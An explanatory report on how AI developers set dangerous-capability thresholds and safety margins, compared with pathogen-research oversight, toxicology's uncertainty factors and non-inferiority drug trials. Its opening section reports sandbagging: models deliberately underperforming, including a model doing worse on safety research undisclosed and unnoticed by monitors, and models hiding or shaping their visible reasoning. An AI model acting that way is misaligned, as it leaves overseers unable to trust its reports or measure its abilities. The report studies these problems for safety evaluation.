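Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a more serious threat to a capability test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 advanced systems, examined sandbagging in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes underperform when told to, but AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

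That reassurance is now out of date. Astra can underperform when instructed to without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that the model had also done worse work on some safety research without being told to and without disclosing it. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that Astra's scores on tests for dangerous capabilities are too low, but it doesn't show that they are, because the research tasks were not such tests.

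Detection is also getting harder. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how developers could lose the ability to audit models before release. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

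Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it is a reason to doubt low scores but not high ones. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it could get a high score by finding the answers in its test environment. In tests of propensity, good behavior is the result to doubt, because the model may behave well only while someone is watching.

### Small, slow human trials

Uplift trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what people achieve with a model. But participants are expensive and hard to recruit. According to Zhang and colleagues, some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

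Even 153 people were too few, because fewer of them completed the core tasks than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

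The standard formula for sample size shows what a better trial would take. If *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it, each group needs about

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. (The 6.2 comes from that 80% and from the 5% one-sided significance test that the researchers used.) For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, *n* is about 250, more than three times as many people as each group had.

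A trial of that size would take even longer to organize, and this one was already slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while it was running, and participants got access to one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already out.

A small trial can miss a real effect or find a large one by luck. Delay is mainly a problem when a trial finds that a model gives little help, because the next model may give more. A finding of substantial help stays relevant for longer, because newer models are rarely worse.

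### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Developers have to choose between quick tests that prove little and trials that finish too late. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations vary greatly in cost and in the strength of their evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had enough biological knowledge to score highly on most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were not enough for a strong argument that the risk was high either. Anthropic had looked for better evidence, partly by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic did not name the trial, but Hong and colleagues, whose paper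 on a laboratory trial is dated six days before Anthropic's report, thank several of the company's employees for their help.

Anthropic put stronger safeguards in place even though the evidence was ambiguous. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for persuading other companies and governments to act, which Anthropic had also hoped its thresholds would help it do. A developer can take precautions because of its own doubts, but those doubts are a weak argument for competitors to do the same.

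Anthropic gave this account as one of its reasons for changing its policy, so it had an interest in people accepting it. The public evidence still supports the account. The virology scores are high enough that we can't rule out danger, but the laboratory results are too weak to show it.

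## How do other fields handle unclear dangers?

Biologists, toxicologists and drug regulators have had to act on inconclusive evidence for much longer than AI developers have. Some classify by definition. For risky research on pathogens, US officials describe a dangerous kind of experiment in words, then judge whether a particular proposal fits the description. Others classify by margin, measuring where harm begins and setting the limit well below it, as toxicologists have done for food additives since the 1950s.

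### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The term also covers much harmless work, which has confused the debate ever since.

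US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts whose advice was not binding, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Less than four months later, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

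The split over Fouchier's paper was largely about what the virus could do, which no definition of dangerous research could have settled. The members had read the same manuscript, discussed it with the authors and received a classified briefing. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread this way and seemed as harmful as the original strain.

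Practical limits also affected the outcome. Ken Berns, a board member, explains in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to get the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. The board complained that it had become involved too late, and said officials should identify such risks early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to print.

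### "Reasonably anticipated"

To catch risky experiments early, officials have to judge work that nobody has done yet. Most US policies since 2012 have therefore covered research that is "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain results. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces how the tests for which research is covered changed up to 2024. The table adds the policy of July 2026.

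| Year | Research that needs extra review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Work with one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins that could have one of seven listed effects | The agency funding the work |
| 2017 | Work that could enhance a pathogen into one that is "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people | The health department, above the funding agency |
| 2024 (Category 2) | Work that could enhance a pathogen into one likely to spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease | The research institution, the funding agency and its parent department |
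| 2026 | Work with any biological agent that could have one of seven listed outcomes and seriously harm society | One review body for the whole government, with a ban on the riskiest work |

Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance, or there would be no reason to do it. Epstein answers that a policy meant to prevent a dangerous experiment cannot wait for the result. That seems right, but it leaves open how likely the result must be. In 2023 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the 2017 framework gave funding agencies no standard for interpreting the phrase.

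The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines a result as reasonably anticipated if experts in the relevant field would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. This definition identifies whose judgment counts, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a 2% chance of creating a pandemic virus is trivial.

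The 2024 policy also dropped the condition that Epstein considers most important. Under the 2017 rules, researchers could make an enhanced pathogen only if it was a credible source of a future pandemic anyway. Without that condition, they can argue that some unspecified future benefit justifies creating a danger that would otherwise not exist.

### Experiments that fell between categories

The best-known borderline case is a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant that paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the results in mice engineered to carry a human receptor. NIH ruled that the grant fell outside both a 2014 funding pause and the 2017 framework. But it was unsure enough to require the researchers to stop and report back if any combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of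 the original.

The limit depended on the researchers to report. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that the organization holding the grant, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one combined virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. (NIH has also said that the viruses in this project were too different genetically to have become the virus that causes COVID-19.)

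At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, denied it. As Epstein points out, Paul used the term for any research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required the special review. NIH, which funded the project, had also decided that the work did not require that review.

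In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. Whether the researchers had made a virus more deadly therefore depends on which strain the hybrid is compared with. The university had approved the work itself and said it needed no further federal review. *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes complaints from that autumn that unclear rules were hampering research.

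COVID-19 exposed another gap, because a laboratory that created a similar pathogen could have argued that it was not "highly virulent". Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the advisory board wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, since COVID-19 devastated the world despite killing a small share of the people it infects.

The health department assessed only four proposals under the 2017 framework in seven years. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered a survey said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of those 63 misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was written for, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

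### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

The suspension halted work that the 2024 policy had not restricted. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list, which covered dangerous pathogens and toxins in general. But the order's list of dangerous outcomes includes resistance to treatment, a central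 subject of tuberculosis research.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the order's seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread and bringing back an extinct one. The policy denies federal money to work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving such an outcome. Work that "could potentially" do so goes to the new review body, which checks that it does not belong in the banned group.

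The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines "has the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". Whether a project is banned or only reviewed can therefore depend on whether its risk is substantial or just non-trivial. Researchers have to judge this first, and those who fail to recognize and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so cautious scientists will probably avoid any project that might be banned.

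Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Agencies had until October 18, 2026 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy gives them until January. The 2025 suspension remains in force until they do both.

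After fourteen years of rewritten definitions, officials and scientists still disagree about which experiments count as high-risk. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that the terms remain in dispute and that the health department had not adopted the standard terms GAO recommended in 2023. Definitions are useful mainly because they let officials stop an experiment before anyone has measured anything.

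### Dividing by a hundred

Toxicologists start from a measurement. They feed groups of animals different daily doses of a substance and find the highest dose that causes no observed harm, known as the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Then they divide it by uncertainty factors, classically 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

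acceptable daily intake = NOAEL / (10 × 10)

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out the reasoning in *100-Fold Margin of Safety* (1954).

Rats that ate 4,000 milligrams of the sweetener aspartame per kilogram of body weight every day showed no harm, so in 1981 an international expert committee set the acceptable daily intake for people at a hundredth of that dose, 40 milligrams per kilogram. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet soda contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams, so this person could drink at least nine cans a day without exceeding the limit.

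Regulators can add further safety factors when data are missing. A 1996 US law requires an extra factor of ten to protect infants and children from pesticides, unless reliable data show that a different factor is safe. Missing data therefore lead to a stricter limit, so a company that wants a looser one has a reason to produce the data.

Critics object that the factors are conventions. No experiment showed that ten is the right number for either purpose, and Lehman and Fitzhugh presented the hundredfold margin as a target rather than an absolute measure of safety. The margin is far too large for some substances and may be too small for others. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in people but does much less harm to rats. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each ten into two smaller factors, one for how the body processes a substance and one for how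 its tissues react, so that measured values could replace the defaults, which still apply where there are no measurements.

The starting dose has a worse problem, because a poor study can make a substance look safer. If none of 10 rats falls ill at some dose, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%, compared with about 6% if none of 50 falls ill (both at 95% confidence). A small study is more likely to miss harm, so it tends to produce a higher "no-effect" dose and a higher limit. In 1984, the statistician Kenny Crump proposed estimating the dose that causes a small, fixed amount of harm and using the lower end of that estimate's margin of error. Weak data then lower the limit instead of raising it. AI developers face the same problem when weak elicitation produces a reassuring score.

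### Margins in drug trials

Drug regulators often want to know whether a new drug is about as good as an existing one. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so before researchers see the data, they decide how much worse the new drug could be and still be acceptable. This is called the non-inferiority margin. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two steps for setting it. Researchers first estimate from past trials how much the existing drug helps, and then decide how much of that benefit it would be acceptable to lose, which for heart drugs is often half.

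*Dabigatran versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Connolly et al., 2009) used this method in a trial of 18,113 patients at risk of stroke. The margin was a ratio of 1.46, so dabigatran would fail if the data were consistent with a rate of strokes and similar clots 46% higher than with warfarin. The ratio for the lower dose was 0.91, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.11, so the drug passed because the whole interval was below 1.46. Two years later, a trial of another drug against warfarin used a margin of 1.38, also to preserve half of warfarin's benefit. The margin is therefore partly a convention here too, but researchers can't adjust it to suit their results.

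A new drug fails unless the evidence shows it is within the margin, so a drug tested in a small trial with a wide interval will usually fail. People tend to read AI trials the opposite way. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, which sounds reassuring, but its interval ran up to 2.62. If the researchers had decided beforehand that AI must not double a novice's chances, the models would have failed.

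Non-inferiority trials have two weaknesses that matter to AI developers. Running a trial carelessly can help a drug pass, because patients who skip their pills do about equally well on either drug. Also, if each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of acceptable losses can end with a drug that barely works, which statisticians call biocreep. The same problem arises for AI models when each one is compared with the one before it.

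### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British commission in the early days of the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads.

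The ferret experiments followed the same pattern. In 2010, officials could have stopped them by withholding funding, but nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. By the end of 2011 they knew it could, and the only decision left was how much of the two finished papers to publish.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to choose options they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong. This is more permissive than the precautionary principle, which favors restraint wherever serious harm is plausible. His advice suits a model that a company hosts and can withdraw. It fails if the first sign of a mistake is a pandemic, and it is poorly suited to open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies.

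### What carries over to AI models

AI developers can copy the practice of fixing margins in advance. A developer could state before a trial how much extra help to an attacker it would tolerate, then treat the model as dangerous unless the whole interval falls below that figure. The figure would be as arbitrary as a toxicologist's ten, but an inconclusive result would then lead to more caution, and the developer would have no reason to keep its trials small. (Some developers already use margins of other kinds.)

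The practice of naming reviewers also applies to AI. The 2026 pathogen policy requires the review body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The NSABB published its vote on Fouchier's paper along with the minority's reasons, so anyone can see that the case was close and why. If a company announces only that a model is below a threshold, outsiders have much less information with which to judge that decision.

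Toxicology's uncertainty factors do not carry over to AI, because AI has no dose scale. A smaller dose of a poison generally does less harm, but nobody knows whether a model that scores 5% on a virology test is a tenth as dangerous as one that scores 50%. Developers can still name each gap in the evidence separately, as toxicologists do when they use one factor for the step from rats to people and another for differences between people. A developer could state how much of its margin covers the step from proxy tasks to a real attack, and how much covers attackers who are more skilled than its testers.

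The pace of AI development is the other large difference. Aspartame is the same molecule that rats ate in the 1970s, so the old studies still apply. Connolly and colleagues followed their patients for about two years, during which dabigatran did not change. AI developers release new models every few weeks, so a trial can be out of date before its results appear.

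## How do developers set test boundaries and safety margins?

The first company policies called for early and frequent testing to keep up with this pace. Developers can't test a model continuously during training, so it might cross a danger threshold between tests. They can guard against this by acting while scores are still well below that threshold and by limiting how much a model may grow before the next test.

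### Buffers of compute and time

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model's training would have needed if training methods had never improved. If a company uses twice as much computing power and its methods have become twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because developers can improve a finished model with better tools or with fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training.

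Anthropic also aimed to build a safety margin into the tests, so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, for example, it should start failing the tests at 100. A model that passes at 99 units continues training and is tested again at 396 units at the latest, which is four times as much compute. It fails that test while still about a third below the 600 units at which it would become dangerous.

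The fourfold interval uses up most of the sixfold buffer, leaving only the rest to cover errors in the tests. If weak elicitation kept the tests from catching models below 160 units, a model could pass at 159 and reach 636 before its next test.

If a model failed the tests before Anthropic had the next level of security in place, the company would pause training and find out whether the tests had been too cautious. If the tests were not too cautious, training could resume only once the security was ready. If the model had already crossed the danger line, Anthropic would lock down access to its files, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

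This scheme was hard to calibrate. To make a test catch models at a sixth of the dangerous level, a developer has to know how capable a dangerous model would be and how scores rise with compute, and in 2023 nobody had a dangerous model to measure. The sixfold buffer was a convention, much like the toxicologists' factor of ten, rather than an engineering tolerance.

By May 2025, Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) still used the fourfold step but allowed up to six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements between full rounds of testing. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar months because it could not measure their effect, and it called measuring effective compute an open research question. The policy replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. Staff also had to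 make an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, had a similar schedule. It aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It promised an adequate safety buffer but didn't give its size. The buffer would have to cover more than a sixfold increase in effective compute to give the protection that Anthropic wanted.

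These schedules are no longer in use. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Deciding whether a model meets that description takes judgment, whereas staff could not easily argue about a fourfold step. The company also makes that judgment when it most wants to release the model.

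### Alerts, indicative thresholds and yellow lines

Developers have kept warning levels longer than compute buffers. In announcing its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described "early warning evaluations" that would show when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level, and said it would run them often enough to have notice before the model got there. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The company has less time to prepare once a model crosses this threshold, although the model is not yet dangerous by Google's definition.

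In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) built a broader assessment around these tests, including an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels. Unlike an alert threshold, which is a result on a test, a tracked level describes an ability, so Google needs further tests to find out whether a model has it. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards in proportion to a risk that is significant but not yet critical.

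The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "indicative thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Reaching a threshold can lead OpenAI to do slower and more expensive work, such as testing by outside experts, but it does not settle the classification. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence.

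Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, attaches safeguards directly to its warning level. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
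| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk falls |

The institute tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers and finished in July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, as were a few models for copying themselves and for deception. For biology and chemistry, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that a firmer conclusion would need more detailed threat modeling. (All 18 models are now well behind the best ones.)

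Here the warning level had its own gray zone, even though an early warning is supposed to be easier to judge than the danger itself. A developer following the scheme would still have had to decide whether to strengthen its safeguards.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Most warning levels are scores on tests that a model takes alone. Anthropic also set boundaries for uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance, in the trial of Claude Opus 4 that asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (July 2025). It listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

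The participants were outside contractors in groups of eight to ten. They could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints about which to choose. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

People with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25% (give or take 13 points), an uplift of 2.53 times. A group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model Anthropic released at the same time, averaged 42% (give or take 11), an uplift of 1.70. Every participant made critical failures. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached an uplift of 1.53 under the same grading.

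According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anything in between would be in the gray zone.

Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it considered the model's result, 2.53, too close to the lower line to rule the danger out. It decided that Sonnet 4, at 1.70, did not need them. The line Anthropic applied was therefore somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, but it never published the number.

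No model could have reached the upper line of a fivefold uplift, because the internet group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times that. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since the internet group's score left room for a gain of only 75. On that reading, the trial could clear a model or leave it in the gray zone, but it could not show that a model was dangerous.

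The ratio also depends heavily on the internet group, which had at most ten people. If their true average was 38%, the top of the stated range, the same 63% gives an uplift of only 1.7. If it was 12%, the uplift is more than 5.

Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still used a similar threshold, to be cautious. That margin would be generous if most people with a good plan failed in the laboratory, but nobody knows how many would. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures. The trial found no sign that Claude helped, but even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think.

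Anthropic gave Opus 4 several other tests, each with its own kind of boundary. The tests below all informed the same decision, except the creative biology questions, which were for a higher threshold that covers helping state weapons programs.

| Test | Boundary | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
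| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 |
| Getting DNA past suppliers' screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Creative biology questions | No clear boundary | 45%, against 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
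| Conversations with biosecurity experts | No fixed boundary | Substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon |

Opus 4 scored above the threshold on the first virology task but far below it on the questions about weapons, so Anthropic had to use judgment to weigh the results against each other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the middle zone. Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation of results in that zone, and after looking at all the evidence, the company left Sonnet 4 with the ordinary safeguards.

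The boundaries also rest on different kinds of reasoning. The 2.8 boundary came from an analysis of risk, while 22.1% is what a group of virologists scored. Beating the virologists is a milestone for a model, but the score itself is no reason to think an attack becomes feasible at that point.

### When the interval covers the line

Sample size affects whether a result counts as ambiguous. Suppose a developer has set a danger line at an uplift of 3 and gives a task to two groups of 40 people, one with the model and one without. Eight people (20%) succeed without the model and 16 (40%) succeed with it, so the measured uplift is 2.

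For two groups of *n* people with success rates *p* without the model and *q* with it, the standard 95% interval runs from (*q*/*p*) ÷ *k* to (*q*/*p*) × *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *p*)/(*np*) + (1 − *q*)/(*nq*)])

With 40 people in each group, *k* is about 2.07. With 160, it falls to about 1.44, because quadrupling the group size halves the uncertainty term in the exponent.

| People per group | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Uplift | 95% interval | Is a danger line of 3 ruled out? |
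|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.97 to 4.1 | No, and not ruled in |
| 160 | 32 | 64 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 | Yes |

The model is equally helpful in both trials. The smaller trial's results are consistent both with the model giving no help and with it quadrupling an attacker's chances. A developer could therefore truthfully report finding no statistically significant uplift even though the uplift might be above the level considered dangerous.

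The number of people needed rises steeply as the line gets closer to the measured uplift. At these success rates, about 130 people per group are enough to show that the uplift is below a line of 3, but a line of 2.5 takes about 425 per group and a line of 2.1 takes almost 9,000. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine their status. The need for more participants is one reason, and it would apply even if the tests were perfect.

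If the developer treated the line as drug regulators treat a non-inferiority margin, the model would fail the trial with 40 people per group. The developer could then add safeguards or pay for a larger trial.

### The EU's safety margin

A statistical interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part and how they performed, not for a test that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, a task unlike a real attack, or improvements that arrive after the test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, February 2025) recommends that developers build "adequate margins of safety" into their thresholds to allow for uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. It argues for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and for leaning toward safety where evidence is limited.

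Companies can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk and to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for possible increases in the model's capabilities after the assessment, abilities the assessment may have missed, and ways people might get around the safeguards.

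The Code states that the margin should be appropriate to the risk but does not specify its size. A company could meet that wording with almost any margin it can defend, and two companies could choose very different margins for the same danger.

Adding a safety margin to the invented trial greatly increases the number of participants needed. If the developer believes better elicitation could raise the uplift by a quarter, it should require a measured uplift below 3 ÷ 1.25, or 2.4, to keep the true uplift below 3. The trial with 160 people per group no longer rules out the danger, because its interval extends to 2.9. At the same success rates, the developer would now need about 640 people per group, almost five times the 130 needed without the margin.

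A realistic margin can make it nearly impossible to clear a model that gives people real help. That may be the right result for pandemic weapons, where wrongly judging a model safe could lead to millions of deaths. But the developer should admit that it has in effect decided to add safeguards, and that another trial of ordinary size is unlikely to change its decision.

Margins also overlap. If one team lowers the threshold to allow for weak elicitation and another allows for the same problem when it interprets the score, the developer has counted it twice. The problem can also be missed entirely if each team assumes the other has dealt with it. Writing down what each part of the margin covers would prevent both mistakes.

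### Would more warning levels help?

In June 2026, a commentator on Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 argued that thresholds defined by an end state, such as the one for novel weapons, push developers toward finding that a model has not crossed them. The novel weapons threshold covers the whole path from designing a weapon to spreading it. Developers can't ethically test whether a model can help along that entire path, which they would need to do to show that it has crossed the threshold, but one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. This bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

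The argument is partly right. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and for each step the evidence suggests an 80% chance that the model gives enough help. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gives enough help with all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. It is then accurate to say that the threshold was probably not crossed. But a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous is far too high to ignore, and a developer who reports only "not crossed" leaves it out.

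Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 suggests that the wording of a threshold does not by itself create this bias. Every participant in the trial made critical failures, which Anthropic could have cited as missing steps, but it did not conclude that the model was below the threshold. Its policy at the time required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below, so doubt about a step led to more caution.

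The commentator's intermediate warning levels would be based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Developers would measure this with data they can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much of the model's work a human has to correct. They would commit in advance to the result that triggers each set of safeguards. If a model reached a level, the developer would have to justify not adding the safeguards for that level. The commentator left the choice of specific levels to people with more expertise.

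Adding more levels adds more thresholds, and test results are unclear near each one. Suppose ability is scored from 0 to 100 and tests are accurate to within 5 points. With one threshold at 60, the result is unclear for models between 55 and 65, a tenth of the scale. With thresholds at 40, 60 and 80, it is unclear for three tenths of the scale. If models are spread evenly across the scale, the developer faces three times as many borderline cases.

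More levels create more borderline cases, but each case matters less. If each level adds a third of the safeguards, placing a model one level too high or too low gives it a third too many or too few. On average, the total effect of mistakes stays about the same, since there are three times as many and each is a third as large. The worst mistake is much smaller, however, because a model missing a third of its safeguards is less dangerous than one missing all of them. For catastrophic risks, limiting the worst mistake is worth the extra arguments about borderline cases.

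A harder problem is that every model may exceed a warning level. Anthropic treated the experts' average score on the virology test as a boundary, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Claude 4 models exceeded it. The company concluded that the test was saturated. Tying safeguards to that boundary would have required them for all three models, including two that the company judged not to need them. A warning level works only while some models still fall below it, so developers would have to keep replacing old levels with harder ones.

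A developer that keeps replacing its levels can also miss a slow change. Opus 4 scored similarly to the previous model on Anthropic's creative biology questions. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence that Opus 4 was below the higher threshold, warning that small steps can hide the crossing of an important threshold. To avoid this, a developer could stop using an old test as a trigger but keep reporting its scores, so that outsiders can see the total change.

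Intermediate levels seem worth adding where a developer can measure a real bottleneck and has a safeguard that fits it. Anthropic says earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated AI research, but it has not yet added them. It does not suggest similar thresholds for weapons in its policy.

### Which score would count as dangerous?

Test boundaries and safety margins need a number, and critics say developers often publish a score without saying what score would have worried them. Two of the tests that Anthropic used for Opus 4 had no clear boundary. Google promised alert thresholds in its framework but did not publish the scores. The newsletter analysis of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes how much the framework relies on the company's internal judgment.

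In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should set the threshold before they run the test. The researchers worked at Pattern Labs, a company that designs security tests for AI models. In their view, a usable threshold is reasonably easy to measure and closely tied to the threat, and experts should be able to agree from the results whether the model has crossed it. They want people to settle disagreements while designing the test, because a dispute is far more damaging once the results are in and a decision depends on them.

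In Gekker and colleagues' running example, a model could help a software developer with no security training attack the power plant or similar site where they work. The developer already knows the network, so testing whether the model can gather information about it from outside would be pointless. The relevant ability is moving from one computer to the next unnoticed. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold at which the model can write code that does this with a high probability of escaping standard security products. A tester can measure that probability, but someone still has to decide how high it must be.

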